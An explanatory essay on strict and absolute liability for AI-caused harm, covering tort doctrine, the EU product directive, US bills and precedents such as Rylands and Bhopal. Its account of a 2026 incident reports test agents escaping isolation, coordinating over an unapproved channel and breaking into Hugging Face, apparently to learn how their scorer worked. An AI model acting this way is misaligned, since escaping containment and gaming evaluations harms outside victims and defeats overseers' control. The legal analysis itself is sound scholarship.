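# Strict and absolute liability for catastrophic harms caused by AI systems

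## How liability law applies when an AI system causes harm

Under strict liability, a person or company must pay for harm it causes, even without proof that it was careless. The defendant can still raise some defences, such as that the victim brought about the harm. Absolute liability removes all or nearly all of those defences. Lawmakers and scholars have proposed versions of both for companies whose artificial intelligence (AI) systems cause severe harm. The proposals became more pressing in the summer of 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out long series of actions on computers by themselves) broke into the systems of outside companies during tests. Such rules would replace the ordinary rule, under which liability depends on fault.

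### Tort claims and negligence

A tort is a civil wrong that does not depend on a contract. One person injures another or damages his property, and the injured person, the claimant, sues for money. Most accidental harm comes under negligence, which is liability that requires proof that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. The claimant has to prove four things:

- **Duty:** the defendant owed the claimant care, as a driver owes it to other people on the road.
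- **Breach:** the defendant did less than a reasonable person in the same position would have done.
- **Causation:** the harm would not have happened without the breach, and it was a foreseeable kind of harm.
- **Damage:** the claimant suffered a loss of a sort that the law compensates.

A claim that fails on one of these fails altogether.

A claimant who wins receives compensatory damages, which are meant to put him where he would have been without the wrong. They cover losses such as hospital bills, lost earnings and the cost of rebuilding a server. The company pays from its own assets and any insurance it has. Because companies have limited liability, shareholders normally lose no more than they put into their shares. An uninsured firm with $10 billion of assets that causes $100 billion of damage will therefore pay at most a tenth of it.

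Strict and absolute liability remove the need to prove fault, which should help claimants who cannot find out what went on inside a developer's computers. They may also lead developers to take precautions that no court would have known to require. But removing proof of fault does not increase the assets a defendant has to compensate claimants for a very large harm, and claimants must still show that the AI system caused their loss. The worst catastrophes might also leave no working court to hear the claim.

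### Defective products

The law already imposes liability without proof of fault mainly for dangerous activities, such as blasting, and for defective products. Legislators have so far placed AI under the rules for defective products.

Even under strict product liability, a claimant must show that the product was defective. *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (Stone, 2026) describes a suit against the developer xAI by a woman who alleges that its chatbot turned photographs of her into sexually explicit images. She pleads all three of the usual types of defect in US law: manufacturing defect, design defect and failure to warn. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a crack in one bottle out of a million, and it fits AI badly because every copy of a model is the same. For a design defect, many US states expect the claimant to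 show that a safer design was feasible. A failure-to-warn claim generally depends on whether the maker knew or should have known about the risk. Courts deciding design and warning claims therefore come close to judging whether the maker was careless, although the law classifies these claims as strict liability.

Someone hurt by flying rock from a quarry doesn't have to explain what was wrong with the dynamite, but someone harmed by a neural network may have to identify which part of the training, or which missing safeguard, made the model unsafe. The developer itself may not know. Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that this opacity, together with the number of companies involved in building and running a system, disadvantages claimants under both strict and fault-based rules.

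The European Union has tried to ease the problem with its revised Product Liability Directive, which gave member states until 9 December 2026 to change their national laws and applies to products that reach the market after that date. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) sets out the main provisions. Software counts as a product however the customer gets it, including as a cloud service, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not fault.

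A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that courts may now consider a product's ability to keep learning after release. Courts can also order the defendant to disclose evidence, and they presume the product is defective if the defendant doesn't comply. Mondaq's *The New Product Liability Directive* adds that they also presume a defect when the product breaks mandatory safety rules designed to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. The defendant can rebut the presumption. These rules shift the law towards claimants, but liability still depends on a defect.

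The larger limit is that only natural persons can claim under the directive, as The Legal 500 notes. If an AI system brought down a hospital's computers, injured patients could sue under it, but the hospital could not.

National law has also lagged. By June 2026 ten countries had published drafts and only Hungary had adopted its legislation, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Five days before the deadline, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had not yet published a draft. In Britain, which the directive does not bind, the Law Commission opened a consultation in October 2026 on treating software and AI as products, and expects to report in late 2027.

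In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law for fault-based claims, the AI Liability Directive, but withdrew it in the second half of 2025 during a wider retreat from regulation. According to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026), each country's own law governs liability outside the harmonised rules, and proving an AI malfunction and finding the responsible party under that law takes complex case-by-case analysis. The hospital in the example would have to rely on national law.

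### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented case for testing these rules dates from July 2026, when agents run by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models, running with weaker safeguards than its public products, could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions. They entered Hugging Face's servers on 11 July and over the following days obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. No human directed them to do this. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

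An outside team from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, examined the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be looking for clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and did not check OpenAI's own report, and OpenAI could redact non-public information.

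The legally important facts date from before July. According to OpenAI, one of its teams noticed the agents' messages and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not see the messages' significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the company's technical report as showing that OpenAI had missed, and failed to act on, several warnings.

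### Who could sue, and on what ground

Hugging Face is the obvious claimant, but it has indicated that it will not sue, and Nvidia has since agreed to buy it, as California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reported. If it had sued, OpenAI would have been the natural defendant because it trained the models and ran the test, with no customer to share the blame. Legal experts quoted in *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?*, a New York Times article in The Indian Express, thought that hacking during a developer's own tests might be one of the clearer cases for liability. They found liability harder to assign when outsiders have modified an open-source model.

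In a negligence claim, Hugging Face could have made a fair case for breach, because the earlier escapes made a later one foreseeable and OpenAI had published the evidence. Whether OpenAI owed Hugging Face a duty of care is less certain, because the loss was largely economic and US courts often reject negligence claims for financial loss when nobody is hurt and no property is damaged. Ramakrishnan argues in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that courts should extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injury when a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing.

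Without the published report and the May warnings, breach would also be hard to prove. Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic revealed that its own models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. Two of the three had not noticed, according to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026). A victim who does not know of an intrusion can hardly show that someone was careless in allowing it. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the New York Times that foreseeability is also in doubt if the harmful behaviour is the first of its kind.

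It can also be hard to prove that a laboratory breached the standard of care. Responding to a later suit, OpenAI's spokesperson said that "every major AI lab" had identified the problem, CBS News reported in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. That argument would have some force in a negligence trial, because if no laboratory can reliably contain its agents, it is harder to show that OpenAI fell below the standard of a reasonable laboratory. Courts can find a whole industry careless, but the claimant then has to prove what the industry should have done. To address this, Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction rule that would let a claimant reach the jury without further evidence of breach if the model had behaved much as a criminal would.

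Claims that depend on intent look weaker. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets anyone who suffers loss from a violation sue. Cohen and colleagues argue that running a capable hacking model with internet access and its safeguards off might violate the statute's clause on recklessly causing damage. But the clause, as they quote it, applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and thereby recklessly causes damage. Recklessness is enough only for the damage, so the claimant must still prove an intentional intrusion, and it is not obvious whose intention that would be.

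The closest precedent lawyers cite is a 1991 decision that upheld the conviction of a man whose self-replicating program spread through university and military computers without further direction from him. But he wrote the program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI believed its agents were confined. No court has yet decided how to assess intent when an AI system breaks into computers. British law may have a similar gap. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it may not cover the negligent or reckless release of a system that can cause real cyber harm.

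The claimant also cannot rely on the rule that makes employers liable for what their staff do at work. If a human employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal test, OpenAI would have been automatically liable. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* reports the view of Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, that the rule does not cover a model because it is neither a person nor an employee.

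Product liability fits no better. The model that did most of the damage was an internal research system that OpenAI had not put on the market, and Hugging Face could not have used the new European directive because it is a company. Strict product liability claims fit public chatbots better. Florida's attorney general included strict liability among the claims in a June 2026 suit over ChatGPT (PPC Land, 2026).

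The suits over the break-in come from parties who were not its victims. On 29 September a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, asked a San Francisco court to order OpenAI to keep its technology out of other people's computers. The suit relies on a California statute that also refers to intentional access. On 16 November the state's attorney general sued OpenAI for unfair competition and for public nuisance, which is conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. OpenAI called the nonprofit's suit "completely without merit" and said that the state was singling it out.

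California's attorney general wants injunctions, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). His complaint cites more than 80 occasions when OpenAI reported losing control of agents in testing. If the court counted each as one violation, the penalties would total a little over $200,000 for each defendant. The court may well count differently, and no court has ruled on any of the allegations.

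### What lawyers said in October 2026

In October, senior figures in the Trump administration argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules, but several lawyers doubted it. Legal experts told Eastland (2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*) that cybersecurity and product law might be too weak, and that few precedents settle who pays or how careful a developer has to be. Calo spoke of "victims without perpetrators". Weil warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

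Others are less worried. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, says existing law has no exemption for AI, and Woodrow Hartzog of Boston University can imagine a case large enough to ruin a company.

The two camps disagree less than it seems. If a developer ignored warnings, as OpenAI appears to have done, the victim has a plausible negligence claim, and Weil's sentence would be too strong. It fits better if the developer took every precaution a reasonable laboratory would and the agent still broke in, because the victim would then bear the same loss alone under a fault rule.

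Two proposals in Congress differ on whether AI developers should be liable for harm they took reasonable care to prevent. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking capabilities, so a court would still have to decide what was reasonable. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would hold developers liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

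## Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

Courts in England, the United States and other common law countries have long made defendants pay for harm from a small group of dangerous activities, even when the defendants took reasonable care. Judges developed this rule, called strict liability, case by case. If building frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) belongs in that group of activities, courts could apply the rule to developers without a new statute.

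### Rylands v Fletcher

John Rylands, who owned a cotton mill in Lancashire, hired engineers and contractors to build a reservoir. The contractors found old mine shafts under the site and did not seal them properly. In December 1860 the water broke through the shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's neighbouring coal mine. Rylands had not been careless himself, and English law did not generally hold people liable for the carelessness of their independent contractors, so a negligence claim against him had little chance.

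Fletcher won on another ground in 1866, when Mr Justice Blackburn held that anyone who brings onto his land something likely to do mischief if it escapes must keep it in "at his peril" and pay for the natural consequences if it gets out. The House of Lords upheld the decision in 1868. Lord Cairns added that the use of the land had to be "non-natural", which later judges took to mean extraordinary or unusual. Blackburn allowed the defendant some excuses, such as the claimant's own fault or an act of God, so the liability was strict rather than absolute.

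English judges later kept the *Rylands* rule narrow. In 1946 the House of Lords refused damages to a munitions inspector injured when a shell exploded inside a factory, because nothing had escaped from the premises. American courts were divided over the rule at first, but most eventually accepted some version of it and applied it to dangerous activities such as blasting, whether or not anything escaped from the defendant's land.

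### The American tests

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, publishes summaries of the common law called Restatements. They do not bind courts, but judges often adopt their wording. Section 520 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, from 1977, lists six factors for deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous:

1. It carries a high degree of risk of some harm to other people or their property.
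2. The harm is likely to be great.
3. Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk.
4. The activity is not a matter of common usage.
5. It is inappropriate to the place where the defendant carries it on.
6. Its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

The judge weighs the six factors together, and an activity can qualify without meeting all of them. Strict liability covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. If a truck full of dynamite explodes, people hurt by the blast can claim damages without proving negligence, but a pedestrian run over by the same truck has to prove it.

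Section 20 of the Restatement (Third), published in 2010, sets a shorter test. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Location and value to the community are no longer separate factors. This helps a claimant suing an AI company, because a judge need not decide whether AI is worth having. But the claimant must show that the risk remains even when customers and users, as well as the developer, take reasonable care, and a risk of purely financial loss is not enough.

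### Why care matters: Indiana Harbor Belt

The best-known explanation of the rule is Judge Richard Posner's 1990 opinion for a federal appeals court in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v American Cyanamid*. In January 1979 a railway tank car leaked acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical, in a yard near Chicago. The company that ran the yard had to pay almost $1 million for the clean-up and sued American Cyanamid, which had made and shipped the chemical. The trial judge held Cyanamid strictly liable, but the appeals court reversed that decision.

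Posner treated negligence as the normal rule because it works well when care can prevent the accident. A company that has to pay for accidents caused by its carelessness will take care, and most of those accidents will stop. Other accidents happen despite care, and the only way to reduce them is to do less of the activity, move it elsewhere, or change how it is done. Strict liability gives the company a reason to consider those changes, because the company has to pay even if it was careful.

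The leak did not fit that description. Acrylonitrile does not corrode a sound tank, and as far as Posner could tell from the record, someone had been careless with the car. He also doubted that shippers could route dangerous chemicals around every city, given how the railway network is laid out. Ordinary negligence law could therefore deal with the problem.

He also said that abnormal danger is a property of activities, not substances. It was therefore not enough for a claimant to show that acrylonitrile was dangerous, and it is not enough to show that AI is. The claimant would have to identify what the company was doing, such as training, testing or releasing a model, and show that this activity was dangerous even when done with care.

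In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil uses a car accident to show what negligence law misses. If he runs someone over in his SUV, a court will ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, a court hearing a negligence claim against an AI developer would probably examine how the developer trained and tested the model, but not whether it should have built the model at all.

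### The case for including frontier AI

Weil argues that courts can and should treat building powerful AI systems that nobody fully understands as an abnormally dangerous activity. In an example written before GPT-5 came out, OpenAI puts that model through all the standard training, testing and evaluation, but a criminal gets past its safeguards and uses it to run a huge internet scam. Weil thinks OpenAI would probably escape liability under current law even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. His case for changing this rests on four premises, each open to challenge.

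Weil's examples of grave risks include a model that helps someone shut down a city's power grid or launch a biological attack. He accepts that experts disagree about the size and timing of such risks. That disagreement would cause trouble in court, because judges have more than a century of experience with dynamite accidents and none with AI catastrophes. A small chance of an enormous loss can be a highly significant risk even if nearly all uses of AI are harmless, as nearly all blasting is. If a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million people, the expected toll would be 100 deaths a year. A claimant would need some evidence for the 1 in 10,000 figure, and nobody knows how to establish it.

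The incidents of 2026 supply part of that evidence. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), OpenAI has notified "dozens of third parties" about its agents' activities, and the agents reportedly scanned the United Nations' website more than 16,500 times. A developer can no longer claim that an agent attacking outsiders was unforeseeable. But the reported damage was to computers and data, so the incidents are stronger evidence that agents escape than that escaped agents will kill people.

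**Reasonable care does not remove the risk.** Weil can cite the AI developer Anthropic, which wrote in a 2024 letter about a California bill that in AI safety "best practices are the subject of original scientific research". If nobody yet knows how to make a very capable model reliably safe, a company can follow every known practice and still release a dangerous model.

A defendant could cite *Indiana Harbor Belt* and argue that the problem was carelessness, not an unavoidable danger. OpenAI ran its July tests with weakened safeguards and missed warnings weeks beforehand, which looks more like the careless handling of the tank car in that case. Weil himself says, when he distinguishes AI from guns, that developers are working on safeguards that could block misuse without impairing useful functions. Unpredictability does not prove that ordinary law has failed, either. In *Liability for AI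 Agents*, Herbosch (2025) disputes the common claim that unpredictability defeats the rules on causation.

Weil replies that the responsible course may be to hold a model back until safety techniques improve. A defendant might argue, correctly in theory, that reasonable care requires holding it back, so care does remove the risk and negligence law is enough. In practice, though, courts seldom find someone negligent merely for carrying on an activity, as the SUV example shows, and Posner thought strict liability should fill this gap. The premise is therefore strong for a model that no known technique can make safe, but weak for an accident that better network security would have prevented.

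**The activity is not in common usage.** This is the hardest premise to defend, because millions of people use AI every day. Weil is concerned with developers, however, and very few companies train frontier models. The Second Restatement's commentary gives some support to this distinction. It treats water in household pipes as common usage, but not water in a large hillside reservoir, which few people have. Similarly, blasting rock to build tunnels is uncommon even though millions of people drive through them.

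The commentary to the Third Restatement is less helpful to claimants. It says that electric wires and gas mains are in common usage, and so exempt from strict liability, because they reach most buildings in a community, even though a single company may run them. A popular chatbot is similar, since one company may run it but many people use it. A judge who followed the example could easily rule against a claimant who blamed the release of a public model. The judge might rule differently if the claimant blamed the training of an unreleased model or a hacking test, because neither reaches anyone's home when it goes as planned.

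**Third parties bear the harm.** People who live beside a quarry did not agree to the blasting and get little from it. Hugging Face was in a similar position in July 2026, since it had no part in OpenAI's test. But many of the people AI harms will be its users. Under section 24 of the Third Restatement, strict liability generally does not protect someone hurt while seeking a benefit from the dangerous activity, like a visitor to a safari park. Such a person would need to rely on negligence or product liability. Third parties could also benefit from AI, for instance if it helps cure a disease.

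Under the older six-factor test, a developer could also argue that AI's value to the community outweighs its dangers. Weil replies that if the benefits do exceed the risks, developers and their customers should be willing to pay for the harm and continue at roughly the same pace. Liability would slow them only when the expected harm approached the benefits. This argument assumes that a developer can charge for most of the benefit it creates, which is doubtful for something like a medical discovery.

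The older of the two American tests suits Weil's argument better, because it lets a judge decide that a very grave risk outweighs doubts about common usage. Under section 20, a strict liability claim fails if the activity is in common usage, however grave the risk.

### Three cases

An agent escaping from a test, as OpenAI's agents did, is the AI accident that most resembles *Rylands*, because a company gathered something likely to do mischief and failed to confine it. Few companies run hundreds of hacking agents with weakened safeguards, and the victims are strangers, so neither common usage nor benefit to the victim is an obstacle to strict liability. Under strict liability, Hugging Face would not have had to prove what OpenAI knew in May.

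Hugging Face would still have had trouble because section 20 as written covers physical harm. Stolen credentials and exposed data probably do not qualify, so the section would give it little. If the same agents had disabled a hospital's equipment and patients had died, their families would have a much better claim. OpenAI would presumably argue that better containment would have prevented the deaths, but the families could then use that argument to claim in negligence.

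Strict liability would not help a victim who cannot identify who caused the harm. In May 2026 hundreds of packages flooded RubyGems, a registry where programmers share code, and the registry had to suspend sign-ups. Dickinson Wright reports that independent researchers traced the attack to OpenAI's agents, partly because some package names contained "oai". OpenAI says it is investigating. If RubyGems sued OpenAI, it would have to prove under any of these rules that the company's agents were responsible for the attack.

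A chatbot that gives bad medical advice is a much worse fit. Suppose it tells a woman to take ten times the safe dose of a drug, and she damages her liver. She was using the chatbot for her own benefit, and chatbots are about as common as cars. Her injury also has little to do with the reasons for calling frontier AI abnormally dangerous, just as a pedestrian's injury from being run over by a dynamite truck has little to do with explosives. She would do better to argue that the chatbot was a defective product. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot to proceed in *Garcia v Character Technologies*, but the parties settled in January 2026. Similar claims against OpenAI are pending in San Francisco, according to National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*.

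When a criminal uses the model, the developer will argue that the criminal caused the harm. The Institute for Law & AI warns that existing law may treat the criminal's deliberate act as breaking the chain of causation between the developer and the harm. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it is unsettled whether AI companies have any legal duty to secure their models against contributing to harm.

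In 1978 the Supreme Court of Alaska held companies strictly liable for an explosion at an explosives storage site, although thieves had set it off to hide their burglary. The court reasoned that theft was one of the dangers of keeping explosives. A claimant could make the same argument about a model that helps people make biological weapons, because misuse is a large part of what makes it dangerous. The argument is harder to make for Weil's internet scam example, because the victims lose money without suffering physical harm and fraud doesn't require an especially dangerous tool.

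So a court could impose strict liability in the cases of the escaped agent and the biological weapon, at least if someone is hurt, but probably not in those of the medical advice or the scam. This covers fewer cases than Weil's slogan of making AI companies pay for the harm they cause suggests. Judges would also have to be willing to extend an old rule to software, and it would take a claimant years of litigation to find out whether they are.

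### The ARCH Act

A legislature could settle by statute whether developing an AI model is abnormally dangerous, so that judges would not have to weigh the factors or consider common usage. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published a model bill for US states that would do this. Section 5(a) of the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, declares that "the development, training, and release of a frontier AI model" by a frontier developer is an abnormally dangerous activity under the state's common law.

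Although the designation is broad, section 5(b) makes developers strictly liable only for catastrophic harm, such as 100 deaths or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The break-in at Hugging Face would almost certainly not qualify. For harm that does qualify, a claimant would not have to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control. The bill leaves the liability of deployers and ordinary users to other law.

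The bill's findings follow the Restatements in citing a grave risk that reasonable care does not eliminate. Where the Restatements consider whether an activity is in common usage, the Future of Life Institute substitutes the activity's concentration in a few companies that profit from it. This avoids the strongest objection to Weil's argument, although gas supply is also concentrated in a few companies that profit from it. A legislature is free to change the test, but this bill would change it, not just apply the old rule to a new technology.

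Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary for lawmakers, gives another reason: "We can't trust the most powerful AI companies to take reasonable care." Even if true, this is a different argument from Posner's. If care would prevent the harm and companies don't take it, negligence law already makes them liable, but their carelessness is hard to prove. Strict liability removes the need to prove it, but the same reasoning would apply to any secretive industry, including many that are not especially dangerous.

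The drafting may also unintentionally extend strict liability to harms that are not catastrophic. The bill calls all frontier development abnormally dangerous "within the meaning of the common law", and section 8 preserves every other claim that state law allows. Someone with a single serious injury could therefore argue that the legislature has settled the common-law question and that the developer is strictly liable. The developer would point to the purpose clause, which refers only to catastrophic harm. A sentence confining the designation to claims under the act would remove the doubt.

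The institute's separate proposal for less extreme injuries is a model product liability bill (Future of Life Institute, 2026), which classes a frontier AI model as a "product" even though it is intangible and can learn. Both proposals are templates with no legal force until a state passes them.

### Bills in Congress and New Jersey

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released her draft CLAIM Act on 7 October 2026. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm and make it easier for third parties to sue. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) also reports that it would make it easier for people harmed by AI to bring claims.

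The draft reportedly imposes liability despite reasonable care. If so, it would go further than the ARCH Act by applying to harm that is not catastrophic. But neither Wu nor Grande mentions liability despite reasonable care, and Congress could make suits easier without it, for example by presuming that a developer was careless unless it proves otherwise. A careful developer could then still avoid liability. The draft should count as strict liability only if its operative wording makes developers liable even when they prove they took reasonable care. On 7 October it had not yet been introduced in the House.

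The Hawley–Murphy bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, is clearer on this point. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place. A company or person would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Murphy said executives could go to prison.

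Hawley has described his aim as "if you break it, you pay for it", which would be strict liability, but his bill requires fault. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes a newspaper article in which he wrote of making companies liable when they design agents "in a reckless fashion". If the bill had been law in July, it would have been easy to show that OpenAI knew its agents could hack, because it was measuring how well they did it. The dispute would have been over whether its safeguards were reasonable, and a developer with excellent safeguards would owe nothing even if its agents did the same damage. But the threat of prison makes fault a sensible requirement, since few people would want to jail an engineer who had done everything right.

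The senators announced the bill on 1 October. In *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, Graham (2026) reports that they have introduced it, which is the first formal step in Congress. The bill has support from both parties, but its prospects are uncertain because Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation of AI.

New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 concerns ordinary injuries. According to National Law Review, it would make a chatbot's provider liable for any injury a user suffers from using the chatbot, even if the provider had taken all reasonable care and had no contract with the user. The woman who took ten times the safe dose could sue under the bill, although her claim would be weak under the rule for abnormally dangerous activities. The bill would not cover Hugging Face's losses, because the company was not using a chatbot when the agents broke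 in.

New Jersey's bill A5607 covers almost any program that simulates conversation, including a shop's customer-service assistant, and its definition of a provider could include the shop. It is unclear whether the user would have to prove a defect, as New Jersey's current product liability law requires. If not, the bill would be stricter on everyday chatbots than the rule for abnormally dangerous activities is on many hazardous industries. It is hard to see why the provider of a chatbot that recommends shoes should face stricter liability than a railway that carries acrylonitrile. Legislators introduced the bill on 5 October 2026, and on 19 October an Assembly committee approved it and sent it to the Appropriations Committee. Neither house has passed it.

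## Absolute liability and the defences it removes

Absolute liability removes defences that strict liability allows, such as that an earthquake, an enemy army or a burglar caused the harm. Lawyers use the term loosely, and most regimes called absolute keep one or two defences. In the criminal law of some countries, such as Australia, the term instead describes an offence for which even a reasonable mistake about the facts is no excuse. What a developer would have to pay for therefore depends on the defences listed in the particular law.

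### The defences

English law excuses a defendant under *Rylands* if the escape was caused by an act of God, a natural event so extreme that nobody could be expected to provide for it. In 1876 an appeal court excused a landowner whose ornamental lakes burst in exceptionally heavy rain. An AI equivalent might be a flood that disabled the computers monitoring a dangerous model.

The deliberate act of a stranger is also an excuse. In 1913 the Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for much of the British Empire, excused the occupier of a building after someone blocked a washbasin and left the tap running, flooding a tenant below. The defence fails if the defendant should have foreseen the interference and guarded against it, so courts must consider carelessness under a rule meant to apply without it. Of the defences, this one matters most for AI, because so many of the catastrophes people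 worry about involve hackers, thieves or malicious customers. An enemy soldier's attack is also the act of a stranger, but treaties and statutes usually list war separately.

The victim's own fault or consent to the danger can reduce or defeat a claim. A hospital that gave an AI agent its administrator passwords and ignored repeated warnings might face such a defence.

English law sometimes protects a company whose dangerous activity Parliament authorised, such as a waterworks whose high-pressure main bursts without negligence. Complying with safety rules is a separate, weaker defence that does not normally defeat strict liability, though legislators can change that. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) describes an Illinois bill that would give developers some protection from suits over the largest harms if they had not acted intentionally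 or recklessly and had published safety reports.

### M.C. Mehta and Bhopal

India's courts have gone furthest in removing these defences. On the night of 2 December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal run by the Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American chemical company, and killed thousands of people. A year later oleum, a fuming form of sulphuric acid, escaped from a factory in Delhi belonging to Shriram Foods and Fertiliser Industries. M.C. Mehta, a lawyer, had a case pending before the Supreme Court to close Shriram's plants, and two legal bodies then applied for compensation for people the gas had harmed.

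In the Supreme Court of India's *M.C. Mehta v. Union of India* (1986), Chief Justice P.N. Bhagwati listed the exceptions to strict liability in English law: act of God, act of a stranger, the victim's default, the victim's consent and, in certain cases, statutory authority. He rejected them all, writing that a nineteenth-century English rule could give no guidance for a modern industrial economy. Under the rule he adopted instead, an enterprise engaged in a "hazardous or inherently dangerous" activity must compensate everyone harmed by an accident in its operation, however careful it was.

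Bhagwati gave several reasons for absolute liability. People hurt by a factory cannot work out which process or substance injured them. Only the enterprise has the resources to discover the hazards and guard against them. And if the law lets it run a dangerous business for profit, it must treat the cost of accidents as an overhead. The first two reasons fit a frontier AI developer well, since outsiders cannot inspect its training runs. The third would apply to any profitable company, so it does not justify limiting this liability to dangerous activities.

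Even with these defences removed, an Indian claimant would still have to persuade a judge that training or running a model is hazardous or inherently dangerous. The ruling also describes a duty to people who work in a factory or live around it, which may not cover people an AI system hurts on another continent.

The court also adopted an unusual rule that compensation must depend on the "magnitude and capacity of the enterprise", so that a larger and more prosperous company pays more for the harm it causes. Bhagwati justified the rule as a deterrent but gave no formula. Under this rule, compensation does not depend only on the loss. If two developers each caused $1 billion of damage, the richer one would owe more.

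The judges had four days after the hearing to write the decision, and they did not apply the new rule to Shriram. They told a legal aid board to bring the victims' claims in the ordinary courts within two months. Later judges applied the rule. In a 1996 case over toxic sludge, the Supreme Court held that it suited Indian conditions, according to a summary by InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law.

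Bhopal's victims got little from the absolute liability rule. In February 1989 the Supreme Court ordered Union Carbide to pay $470 million in full settlement. The Indian government had claimed more than $3 billion, and Union Carbide's sales in 1988 were more than $8 billion. Officials eventually accepted claims from more than half a million people, so the settlement averaged less than $1,000 each before interest. According to InforMEA, in deciding what sum would be "just, equitable and reasonable", the court referred to the capacity rule, which ties compensation to the size and means of the enterprise. It also considered the difficulty of enforcing an Indian judgment in the United States, where Union Carbide had most of its assets. In 2023 the court refused the government's request to reopen the settlement.

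Bhopal shows how much absolute liability might have mattered at trial, although it is not a fair test of the rule, because the leak came before the *Mehta* ruling and the case was settled with no finding of liability. Union Carbide maintained that a disgruntled worker had deliberately let water into the tank. Under the *Rylands* exceptions, the parties could have spent years arguing about whether this happened and whether the worker counted as a stranger. Neither question would have affected liability under *Mehta*. But a more generous rule would not have enabled an Indian court to reach Union Carbide's American assets, and a foreign victim of an American AI developer could face the same difficulty.

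### Cosmos 954

The clearest international example of the term "absolutely liable" is in Article II of the *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972), which applies it to a launching state whose space object causes damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight. The state must pay even if a private company launched the object. If one country's satellite hits another's in orbit, liability depends on fault, presumably because both countries, unlike people on the ground, chose to take part in a risky activity.

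The treaty makes no exception for war, natural disaster or sabotage. The launching state has one defence. It pays less, or nothing, to the extent that the claimants caused the damage through gross negligence or on purpose. It loses this defence if it was breaking international law. The treaty does not cover harm to the launching state's own citizens or to foreigners taking part in the launch.

In January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris, some of it lethal. The Soviet Union said the reactor was designed to be completely destroyed on re-entry. Under absolute liability, it is no defence that a machine behaved contrary to its design. Canada still complained in its statement of claim, reproduced in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), that the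 Soviet Union had given no warning and had been slow to answer questions. Canada did not need to prove either complaint, but evidence of misconduct is useful in a negotiation.

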